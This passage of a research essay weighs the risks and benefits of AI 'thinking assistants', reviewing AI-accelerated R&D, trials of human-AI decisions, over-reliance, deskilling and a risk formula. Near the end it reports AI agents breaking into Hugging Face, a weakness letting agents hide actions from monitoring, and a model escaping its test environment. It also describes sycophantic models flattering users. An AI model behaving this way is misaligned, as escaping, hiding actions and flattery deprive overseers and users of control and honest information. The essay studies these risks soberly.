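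METR's finding surprised people who follow the subject closely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in a later report. In its IPO documents, it warned that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

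Anthropic's researchers told METR that research advanced mainly with AI as an assistant and seldom through work it did entirely alone. People were still making the decisions, and progress apparently still doubled. This is the best evidence so far for the pessimist's claim that a system can speed up dangerous AI while a person stays in charge. But "assistant" here includes agents that write code for hours before anybody looks, and METR's published findings don't separate them from conversations that improve a researcher's thinking. Those conversations could account for most of the acceleration or a small part of it.

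### Whether faster research feeds on itself

A one-off doubling in the speed of AI research would bring dangerous AI forward by a limited amount. The greater fear is that each improvement makes the next one quicker. In the simplest economic model, AI does all the research, and AI that is twice as good does it twice as fast. Let r be the number of times AI quality doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. Ideas usually get harder to find, which lowers r. If r is exactly 1, progress keeps a steady pace. If r is 1.5, each doubling of quality takes about 21% less time than the one before, so progress keeps accelerating. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer, so progress slows.

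Nobody knows r well, and research also needs computers and experiments, which smarter AI can't provide on its own. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next twelve months, but its view changed several times during the study and it has no confidence in the conclusion. Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on human ratings, expects much faster gains within a year or two and thinks developers should probably slow down now.

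A live assistant can't drive such a loop by itself, because the model above assumes that AI supplies all the research effort, while the assistant only adds to a person's. By Amdahl's law, the time researchers spend on decisions they keep for themselves limits how much any assistant can speed up their work, however much it improves. The loop starts when a company lets AI make those decisions too. Apart from any speedup, a good thinking assistant might bring that day closer, because a researcher's choices among its suggestions, like a Loom user's choices among branches, are good training data for a model that would replace her.

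## What assistants have done to human work and judgement in trials

METR's study of Anthropic covers one company, whose staff use new models before anyone else can. A live thinking assistant would have to help researchers, doctors and officials elsewhere, and improve their decisions as well as their speed. Researchers have tested speed far more thoroughly than the quality of decisions, mostly on programmers, whose output is easy to count.

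### Programmers who work faster, or think they do

In the summer of 2024, Google ran a trial in which 96 of its engineers did a complex programming task with or without AI features. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) estimated in *How much does AI impact development speed?* that AI cut the time spent on the task by about 21%, with a wide margin of error.

METR got the opposite result a year later. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers to do 246 real tasks on mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose whether developers could use AI on each task. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it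 had saved 20%.

The trial had only sixteen participants, and they used models that are now long out of date. But they misjudged their own speed, which still matters because many claims about AI rely on users' own reports, including the productivity estimates from Anthropic's staff.

METR (2026) then repeated the trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, starting in August 2025. AI cut task time by an estimated 18% among the ten developers who had taken part before and 4% among the newcomers, but both confidence intervals include no effect. METR calls the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without it.

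This can hide a large benefit. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time on four of them and doesn't speed up the other six. The true saving is 20%. If she keeps three of those four out of the trial, the researchers see seven tasks and measure a saving of 7%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, though it can't say by how much.

### More code, slightly more software

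Studies of ordinary work avoid that problem, but they lack random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief asked staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed per month. A pull request is a bundle of code changes that colleagues review before it is added to the product.

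The company reached the target in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and had doubled after about nine months of use. Developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. He and his colleagues also regard the company as an unusually favourable case, because it paid for unlimited AI use. The gains were mostly in newer projects, with almost none in old ones, which may help explain why METR's first group, who worked on mature code, got so little help.

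Much of the burden fell on reviewers. Each handled about twice as many pull requests, and automated review soon covered more of them than human review did. Human reviewers also increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, so the company saw no obvious harm during the study. That could mean automated review works well, or that some mistakes take longer to surface.

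*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looks for the same effect in open-source projects at 224 organisations working on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor, so a few prolific users may account for most of it.

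Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, asked how much of the extra code becomes software that people use. They compared more than 100,000 developers who took up AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Tools that suggest code as the programmer types raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the rise to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. In four app marketplaces, new apps became somewhat more common, but total use of new apps did not grow.

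Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the stages that still depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. As a simplified illustration, let C be the amount of code and H the human effort spent reviewing and releasing it, with equal weights and both starting at 1. Output is then (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). If C triples and H stays the same, output rises by 24%, and no further increase in C can raise it more than 26% above its starting level.

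Judgement about what to build and whether it works is now the scarce input, which is a reason to want thinking assistants. An assistant could be more useful than another tool for writing code if it really improved people's judgement.

### Deciding with an assistant

The broadest evidence comes from *AutoAnalysis*, in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read 420 papers and extract 1,955 comparisons between people working with generative AI and people working alone. On average, people with AI did better by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical person with AI did better than about 70% of those without it.

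In the 171 comparisons where researchers also tested the AI alone, the person and the AI together did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This comparison slightly disadvantages the combination, because the better of two noisy scores is more likely to have been raised by chance. The results also vary widely between studies, and the human checks on the agents' work were small. However, Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024 in an almost completely different set of studies, most of them on older kinds of AI.

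In the trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without a language model, and those who had the model did not do significantly better. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the scores as 76% with the model and 74% without. The model alone scored 16 points above the unaided physicians, so the physicians who had it gained almost nothing from a tool that was better at diagnosing these cases than physicians working alone.

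Members of the public did worse still. According to the current version of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios. Those with access to one of three models were no better than the control group at deciding what to do, and were worse at identifying the condition. The models did well by themselves, but people using them did not, partly because people and models didn't exchange all the information they needed and people had difficulty using the models' suggestions.

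Other trials found a benefit. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about how to treat patients, and those with GPT-4 scored higher. These questions are closer to an adviser's work than diagnosis is because they have no single right answer, though experts had agreed in advance how to mark them. How the AI presents its advice also makes a difference. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a radiology experiment in which a model's standard answer raised accuracy by 5 points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5. Neither gain was statistically significant, though physicians who got some form of advice did better overall.

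### Forecasting with an assistant

Forecasting is a good test of judgement because the answers don't exist yet and can later be checked against events. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) reports a trial in which 991 people answered six forecasting questions. Some could consult a model instructed to reason like an expert forecaster, and others could consult one deliberately made overconfident. Both groups were 24–28% more accurate than the control group.

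Oddly, a deliberately bad adviser helped nearly as much as a good one. People may have picked up useful facts from it and ignored how confident it sounded, or they may have copied its numbers, which were still better than their own guesses. The control group also had an AI, but a weaker one that gave no numerical predictions, so the trial doesn't show how much better people forecast with an assistant than with nothing.

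In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) looked at how people used the advice. In her pilot study, 78 participants worked in teams of three on live questions from a betting market, and each entered their own forecasts. She measured their error with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened. Her scale runs from 0 to 100, where lower is better and someone who says 50% every time scores 25.

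| Forecasters | Number | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| The AI models alone | 4 models | 5.5 |
| The betting market | – | 3.5 |

The 42 people with AI had an average error of about 13.6, hardly better than the 14.7 of those without it. But one small group of them did better than any of the models, and another would have done better by answering 50% every time. Ming thinks the second group used the model to reinforce what they already believed.

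The groups are tiny, and Ming sorted people into them afterwards by how they had worked. The nine best forecasters also scored much higher on tests of curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing things from another person's perspective, so they might have done well with any tool. The study is best read as a source of hypotheses, which is how Ming presents it.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) is the closest trial to strategic advice. In it, 346 managers and three trained investors predicted which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, while fundraising was still going on. Given identical descriptions, the best model put about 79% of pairs of projects in the right order, and the best human forecaster about 60%. Combining the human and AI forecasts did not beat the best model. Picking winners from descriptions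 is a small part of strategy, and the managers couldn't discuss their choices with an AI.

### AI forecasters on their own

Forecasting systems that work without people have improved very quickly. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the institute could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated from them since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a human score from two years ago. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time.

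Metaculus, a forecasting site, made a more direct comparison in a tournament that began in January 2026, in which ten professional forecasters and a team of bots answered the same 99 questions. The professionals won by an average of 1.25 points per question, down from about 20 in the previous tournament in 2025. The 2026 gap was small enough to be chance, though nine of the ten professionals still scored higher than any single bot. On 5 September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth.

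We can infer little from these results about people who use such systems as advisers. The diagnostic trial showed that a model can be much better than doctors without making them better. A forecaster who trusts an excellent system completely will match its accuracy, but she will be passing on its judgement instead of using her own.

The questions in these tournaments also differ from the ones decision-makers ask. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes ordinary forecasts from conditional ones, which give the probability of one event if another happens first. A health minister needs conditional forecasts, such as how many people will die if she closes the schools and how many if she doesn't. The Forecasting Research Institute found in about 2025 that models did significantly worse on such questions. Even a perfect conditional forecast could mislead the minister, because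 governments tend to close schools when an outbreak is already bad. Deaths might be higher where schools close even if closing them saves lives.

### Relying on AI too much

An assistant can also make judgement worse. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a dermatology study in which 46 physicians each answered 16 questions with a model's help, without being told that some of its answers were wrong. Their accuracy rose overall, but they also accepted some of the model's wrong answers. The model was right on about 86% of the questions the researchers drew from, so a doctor who always agreed with it would have been wrong on about one in seven.

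People also seem to think less hard when they use AI. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Thought* (2025), the Microsoft researcher Sarkar describes a survey that he and his colleagues ran of 319 knowledge workers. They reported putting less effort into critical thinking with AI than without it, and the effect was larger among those who trusted the AI more and themselves less. In a separate account of this work, Sarkar and colleagues say that people may check AI output less carefully when they think a task is unimportant and more carefully when the stakes are high. This is mildly reassuring, but it relies on people's reports of their own effort, and the developers in METR's trial were badly wrong about their own speed.

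Flattery makes the problem harder to notice. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more than people did. In their experiments on personal conflicts, with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering answers became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better and trusted the model more. The experiments measured what people said they would do, not what they did later, and quarrels between friends may be a poor guide to professional decisions. But the participants' preference for flattering answers helps explain why training on users' ratings makes models sycophantic.

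Users may also lose skills they stop practising. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI that spots growths on the screen, and in 22.4% afterwards, when working without it. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload might explain some of the drop. The AI was also an image detector, which is quite unlike an assistant that argues with its user.

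Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial with 52 programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with AI help scored about 50% on a quiz, compared with 67% for those without. The quiz came straight after a short task, so it measured learning, not the loss of an existing skill. Still, a person who hasn't learned a subject will find it hard to notice when the assistant is wrong about it.

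### Many people and a few models

All these trials measure people separately. If thousands of people take advice from the same few models, their mistakes may become more alike, which could do more damage than any one person's mistakes.

Suppose 100 officials each estimate how many hospital beds a country will need, and the country uses the average. If a typical estimate is off by s, and the correlation between any two officials' errors is ρ, the typical error of the average is s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/100). Without AI, let s be 10% and ρ be 0.1. Most of the individual errors cancel out, and the average is off by about 3.3%. Now suppose all the officials use the same assistant, which halves each official's typical error to 5% but raises ρ to 0.7 because they all absorb the same mistakes. The average is now off by about 4.2%, so the country's estimate is worse even though each official's is better.

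The numbers in this example are invented. The formula is standard, but no published study has measured how much a shared assistant raises the correlation between people's errors in real decisions. If the correlation rose only to 0.3, the error would be about 2.8%, and the country would be better off. So the claim that shared assistants will produce shared disasters is a theoretical argument, and how much it matters depends on the size of that unmeasured increase.

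There is some evidence for parts of the argument. Sarkar cites studies in which groups using AI came up with a narrower range of ideas than groups working without it. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) describes the same process in individuals. In its experiment on hiring decisions, people who saw the AI's reasoning trusted it more, but gave up what only they knew in favour of what the model tells everyone. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a review, reports that forecasts improve when different models deliberate together but not when copies of the same model do.

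Groups that combine people and AI models can also outperform groups of either alone. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites work by Abels and Lenaerts on groups of 2 to 16 members, in which people's answers were individually less accurate but more varied than the models', and mixed groups did best. This advantage lasts only while people still think for themselves, and *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) warns that simply feeding AI advice into their decisions may destroy the variety that made their answers useful.

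The shared error would also be harder to catch. The public-health researcher relied on a colleague to catch any bad argument about masks that she missed. If he checks her draft with the same assistant, he may well find the argument convincing too.

Having people write down their own view before they ask the AI may not be enough to fix this, since in Ming's results the people who brought a guess to the model and used it for confirmation did worst. It would still preserve variety in the group's estimates, as long as somebody averages the first guesses and not the ones people hold after the model has agreed with them.

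### Assistants that answer and assistants that ask

Some designers try to avoid over-reliance by building assistants that question the user. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) describes climate-change lessons in which researchers instructed a model to ask students for evidence, raise counter-arguments they had missed and have them compare the options, but never to make the decision. Sarkar describes a less strict prototype, in which a worker reads the sources and builds an outline while the AI adds critical comments that she can dismiss. The AI then drafts text from her outline.

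The best direct comparison is a trial with nearly a thousand Turkish school students practising mathematics, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025). Some students had an ordinary chatbot, some had a tutor built on the same model that gave hints instead of answers, and some had neither. During practice, the chatbot raised scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while the tutor largely avoided this harm.

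This is strong evidence that design matters, because the underlying model was the same, but it doesn't show that the tutor taught students more than ordinary practice did. Teachers had also given the tutor the correct solutions and the common mistakes. A research assistant would lack that help, because nobody can give it the answer to an open question about strategy and tell it to withhold it.

In a smaller study of 204 people that Sarkar cites, Danry and colleagues (2023) found that participants judged the logic of statements better when an AI framed its explanation as a question than when it simply explained. However, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI in studies where it explained itself, though those studies may have differed in other ways.

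Ming's results for forecasting are less encouraging. She gave 30 more people a weak model that she had adjusted to withhold answers and prompt them to reason. Nine of the 30 reasoned back and forth with it in the productive way, compared with nine of 42 in the main study, a difference that could easily be chance. Those who would otherwise have copied the answer could not, and their error rose from 10.4 to 14.9, about the same as people without AI. Users rated the model 1 or 2 out of 10.

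In an experiment with 199 people, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found in *To trust or to think* that the designs that did most to reduce over-reliance were the ones users liked least. Companies build what customers enjoy, so they have a commercial reason to sell assistants that give answers rather than ask questions. An assistant that asks questions suits someone who needs to learn or who must make the final decision herself. It may just get in the way of someone who only needs an accurate number and has a model that is better than she is at producing it.

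### Evidence for each level of assistant

Adaptive software, the least ambitious level, has demonstrations but no controlled trial. The evidence for the coach is indirect. The school tutor and Danry's experiment suggest that hints and questions can improve how people think for an hour or so, but nobody has published a trial of an AI that keeps an adult's own work on track over weeks. The large boost Raemon reported came from human assistants.

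The research collaborator has the most supporting evidence, though nearly all of it comes from programming, diagnosis and forecasting, where researchers can score the results. The evidence supports a real average gain over working alone, with big differences between users. The novices in the computer-based biology trial fit this pattern. None of these trials measured whether an assistant helps a scientist choose a better question or notice that a whole line of work is mistaken.

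No trial has randomly given ministers or company boards an AI adviser on high-stakes strategy and compared how their decisions turned out. The closest evidence comes from the 92 physicians who managed patients on paper and from the Kickstarter forecasts, where the AI did better than the managers and combining the two gave no further improvement.

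## Weighing the danger against the benefit

A thinking assistant could add some danger and still be worth building, if it reduced other dangers by more. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, the main paper behind the Forethought appendices on acceleration, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) make the fullest case that some AI tools would do this. They call rapid AI progress the greatest source of existential risk today and want people to use AI to deal with it.

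### Tools that could arrive in time

Some of the tools they have in mind would improve people's judgement, such as systems that forecast new technologies, check facts or help with difficult moral questions. They expect that a good assistant of this kind could prevent catastrophic decisions by helping people understand fast-changing events. Other tools would help people cooperate. Negotiation software could search for a deal between two rival companies using information that neither would show the other, and an AI inspector could check a country's compliance with a treaty without leaking the country's secrets. They also want tools for particular dangers, including automated research on AI safety, better protection against the theft of AI models, and early detection of new diseases.

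Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt doubt that anyone could bring an important tool forward by decades, because companies will eventually build most of what people will pay for. They think extra effort might speed up the most obviously profitable tools by only weeks or months, but might speed up tools that the market neglects by many months or even years. They think a few months could matter a lot while AI is improving so quickly, because a small shift could bring a protective ability into use before the dangerous ability it protects against.

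Suppose that in month 20 AI becomes able to help someone design a dangerous virus, and in month 22 the market produces software that spots unfamiliar viruses in hospital data. A project that brings the software forward by three months would make it available one month before the threat. But people also need time to build on a new ability, as Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt point out in a footnote. If hospitals take four months to install the software, the world is exposed for six months without the project and three months with it.

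They add that a single group can usually speed up a helpful tool, while delaying a harmful one often requires agreement among everyone who might build it. This makes the plan practical, but it also means that nobody can stop a group that has misjudged its tool. Suppose ten groups are considering a tool that would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 10% chance of deciding to build it. The chance that at least one of them builds it is about 65%.

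Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt concede that tools for cooperation could do harm. Some could help a small clique gain power and keep it at everyone else's expense. They worry particularly about tools for making binding commitments. If a government can rely on an AI to impose the agreed penalty for breaking a treaty, an extortionist can use the same technology to make a threat that everyone knows he will carry out. People might also permanently commit themselves to choices they later regret.

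Even so, they think about 30% of the people working on existential risk should already be concentrating on such tools. They support this with arguments and examples of possible tools, but they don't measure how much any tool has lowered a risk.

### Speeding up protection ahead of danger

Like the proposals to bring forward the skills that safety research needs, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's plan is a form of differential development. The difficulty is helping one use of AI without helping them all. They think new learning algorithms are too general for this and suggest more task-specific work. A group could collect records of decision-makers' mistakes and use them to train an assistant to spot similar ones. It could also build scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it do a particular job, or persuade companies to devote more of their computing power to protective uses.

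They also recommend writing tests for the abilities people want, because developers can train models automatically against a good test. Training against a test sometimes improves a model at other tasks, so they prefer tests where this happens less. For example, training an assistant to spot errors in epidemic planning would probably do little for AI research, while training it to spot errors in the design of experiments might help AI developers as much as anyone.

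Some people doubt that anyone can separate useful capabilities from dangerous ones. The mathematician John von Neumann wrote in 1955 that "useful and harmful techniques lie everywhere so close together" that nobody can sort them. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, takes up this worry and asks whether science will one day discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. He says that whether something is such a recipe depends partly on the order of inventions, since long-range missiles are less dangerous if a working missile shield comes first. This supports differential development. But he also thinks there may be recipes that no defence could stop, and the only protection against those would be to avoid the research that leads to them.

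Nielsen also points out that technologies that make people more intelligent might help humanity resist an AI that escapes control, but might also give malicious people new abilities. A thinking assistant could therefore make a catastrophe caused by an escaped AI less likely and one caused by malicious people more likely.

### What would happen otherwise

Someone deciding whether to build a thinking assistant needs to know how much more dangerous the world would be with it than without it, though people often ask instead how dangerous the model inside it is. Suppose a small company builds the mask researcher's assistant on a model that millions of people already use. A poisoner can ask that model about toxins whether or not the company builds the assistant. The project adds only the danger from the extra help its software would give him, such as a record of his failed experiments.

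The same applies to benefits. If another company would have sold a similar assistant a year later, the project deserves credit only for what the assistant achieves in that year.

This way of counting is right for a single decision, but it can mislead a whole industry. If a hundred teams each add 0.02 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, each can truthfully call its contribution tiny, but together they add two points. A company can also excuse almost anything by saying that a rival would do it anyway. That excuse is weaker if companies copy one another. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that other companies become interested in Anthropic's safety practices once job candidates mention them as a reason for choosing to work there. He also admits that when Anthropic is ahead, it speeds up the whole field. A leading company's decisions therefore also affect what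 its rivals do.

### Three projects and the overlap claim

A team can build a better thinking assistant by writing better software for a model that is already on sale. In that case the overlap claim could be completely true but hardly matter, because the dangerous abilities are already available. The third premise of the pessimist's argument would hold, but the fourth could still fail. The software may add some danger, though. In the biology trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices using the models often did worse than the models alone, and an interface that helped a doctor close this gap would also help a poisoner close it.

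The team could instead take a released model and train it a little further, perhaps to improve its judgement on questions without an answer key. The team then has to consider joint arrival, the weaker form of the overlap claim, and ask whether this training also makes the model better at AI research or at hiding its aims, as critics of work on conceptual reasoning fear.

Or the team could build a new model, stronger than any on sale, to make the best possible assistant. The overlap claim then applies in full, because any dangerous ability that comes with the new model is also new to the world. MIRI is the most pessimistic about this project, at least where the model is a superintelligence. It holds that the same internal machinery that would make such a system work would also make it dangerous, so developers could not find and remove the dangerous part.

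### A simple model of the decision

A short formula can help to compare these projects:

Change in catastrophe risk = u + m × r − f × P

Here u is the danger the tool adds directly, for instance by helping malicious users. The tool brings dangerous AI forward by m months, and each month of lost preparation adds risk r. P is the risk of catastrophe without the tool, and f is the share of that risk the tool removes. The tool makes the world safer if the result is negative.

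The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose P is 10% and an extra year to prepare would lower it to 7.6%, so r is 0.2 percentage points a month. A tool that adds 0.3 points of risk directly and brings dangerous AI forward by one month adds 0.3 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.5 points in total. If the tool also removes 5% of the existing risk, or 0.5 points, it leaves the overall risk unchanged. If it removes 6%, the overall risk falls by 0.1 points, and if it removes 3%, the overall risk rises by 0.2 points.

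The three projects might look like this, with the same P and r:

| Project | u (points) | m (months) | Added risk (points) | Break-even f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better software for a released model | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.4% |
| Light further training of a released model | 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 | 3% |
| A new, stronger model | 1 | 3 | 1.6 | 16% |

For the software project, the direct danger and the lost time are both so small that whether it is worthwhile depends almost entirely on f. The tool could easily be worthwhile if it helped officials avoid a single terrible mistake, but it would achieve nothing if they ignored it. For light further training, the largest harm is lost time, because better reasoning is useful to AI developers and they can copy it. For the new model, the largest harm is direct danger, and to justify building it the developer would have to believe that the assistant alone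 would remove about a sixth of all catastrophic risk. If rivals were about to release something similar anyway, u and m would be much smaller, and so would f.

Researchers have studied some of these inputs far more than others. Uplift trials give rough information about u. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives figures that help estimate m. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose model of AI progress suggests that delaying a leading company's next training run by six weeks, while its other research continues, would delay dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer. If that is roughly right, a small outside team would find it hard to bring dangerous AI forward by a month just by improving an interface. But a tool that speeds up research would affect the work that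 continues during such a delay. By the earlier calculation, a 5% speed-up lasting a year would bring dangerous AI forward by about two and a half weeks.

Nobody has measured f, the share of catastrophic risk that an assistant removes. Trials with doctors, programmers and forecasters show only whether people do better on particular tasks. Treating f as zero out of caution would still be a mistake, because defences against rare disasters hardly ever produce good measurements before the disaster.

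### What the formula leaves out

The most important missing factor is who gets the tool first. An assistant excellent at strategy might help a health ministry contain an epidemic, or help a faction inside a government take control of it. Suppose the tool in the worked example lowers risk by 0.1 points if responsible officials get it first, and raises it by one point if such a faction does. If the faction has a 20% chance of getting it first, the tool raises risk by 0.12 points on average, even though it will probably lower it. Giving the tool to suitable users first could therefore be worth more than improving it. Vetting would help, but a company can only vet users if it keeps the model on its own computers.

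The formula also ignores ordinary benefits, such as cures found sooner and work done faster. Including them means deciding how much extra risk they justify, which depends heavily on the kind of catastrophe. An extra 0.01 percentage points of risk means one expected death if the catastrophe would kill ten thousand people, and about 800,000 if it would kill everyone. Many people would accept the smaller expected toll for a modest improvement in medicine, but very few would accept the larger one.

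Some harms could also make f negative. If thousands of officials rely on the same assistant and absorb the same mistake, the assistant might make a catastrophe more likely even with no malicious users. The inputs are connected, because an improvement that makes an assistant better at finding flaws in a safety plan is likely to raise both f and m. Anyone who chooses a high value for one and a low value for the other therefore has to explain the difference.

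### What tests at release can miss

Companies mostly estimate u by testing a model before they release it. These tests show what the model can do with the software and prompts the testers have at the time. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend scaffolding because it can greatly improve an existing model at particular tasks, but those tasks can include dangerous ones. A model could pass its tests and become much more dangerous months later because someone has written better software for it. Someone who builds a thinking assistant on a released model would therefore be wise to test the combination for dangerous uses, even if the model has already passed.

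Waiting until release to assess the risk can also be too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. In October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026), METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, though the two organisations had not checked the fixes. Amodei now wants the law to require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. Lifland supports this, but thinks people will still have to make contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is so immature.

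Even a perfect test of a model's abilities would leave m and f unknown. It might show that an assistant gives dangerous advice about viruses, but not how much sooner the next model will arrive or whether a minister will make a better decision.

### Which inputs people dispute

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think f could be large for well-chosen tools, and that m is close to zero for tools that have little to do with AI research. Sahil is also optimistic about f because he expects AI to transform how people do research. He expects the part of u that comes from AI protecting itself to stay small for some time, but Demski is less sure that it will. Demski accepts that m will be above zero for less sloppy AI, but argues for it because he believes bad reasoning, by people and machines, is a large part of why P is so high.

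Opponents of acceleration mostly dispute the value of r. If every lost month adds a full point of risk, the project in the worked example adds 1.3 points and has to remove 13% of all catastrophic risk to break even. This explains why Conjecture regards faster public progress as obviously bad, while Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt can regard a little of it as acceptable in exchange for the benefit. The two sides would disagree much less about software for epidemic planning, where m is so small that even a high r adds little risk.

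MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction upward of 90% unless governments respond aggressively. Even at that level of risk, the formula can favor a tool that adds danger. With P at 90% and the other inputs as in the worked example, such a tool breaks even if it removes about 0.6% of the risk. People who expect extinction therefore have the most to gain from a tool that works, but they doubt that many would. On MIRI's view, better reasoning inside an AI company doesn't help much if the company still builds a superintelligence, so f is near zero for an assistant that helps the company do safety research. A tool that helped governments agree to stop, and check that others had stopped, might have a much larger f.

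Amodei disputes that these inputs are fixed. He argues that AI is not a throw of dice with a set chance of disaster, because safeguards, careful training and the willingness to hold back a model can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, grants in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects. But he thinks even Anthropic's best practices are badly inadequate for the superintelligence it is racing towards. Someone who agrees with him can support better software for current models and oppose the training of much stronger ones.

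### Using the models that already exist

That combination became more realistic in 2026, as the leading companies began to slow parts of their own work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training efforts in August, after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, and moved resources to safety. OpenAI paused again in September when a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed training on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

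On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller-scale research continues, and Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) adds that OpenAI wants these limits to change over time and companies to share safety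 standards.

Critics point out that outsiders can check little of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that only Anthropic knows when it had originally planned to start pretraining. The post also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and takes this as a sign that the delay did the company little harm. For people who want thinking assistants, though, it is an advantage that the pauses affected future models and customers could keep using the current ones.

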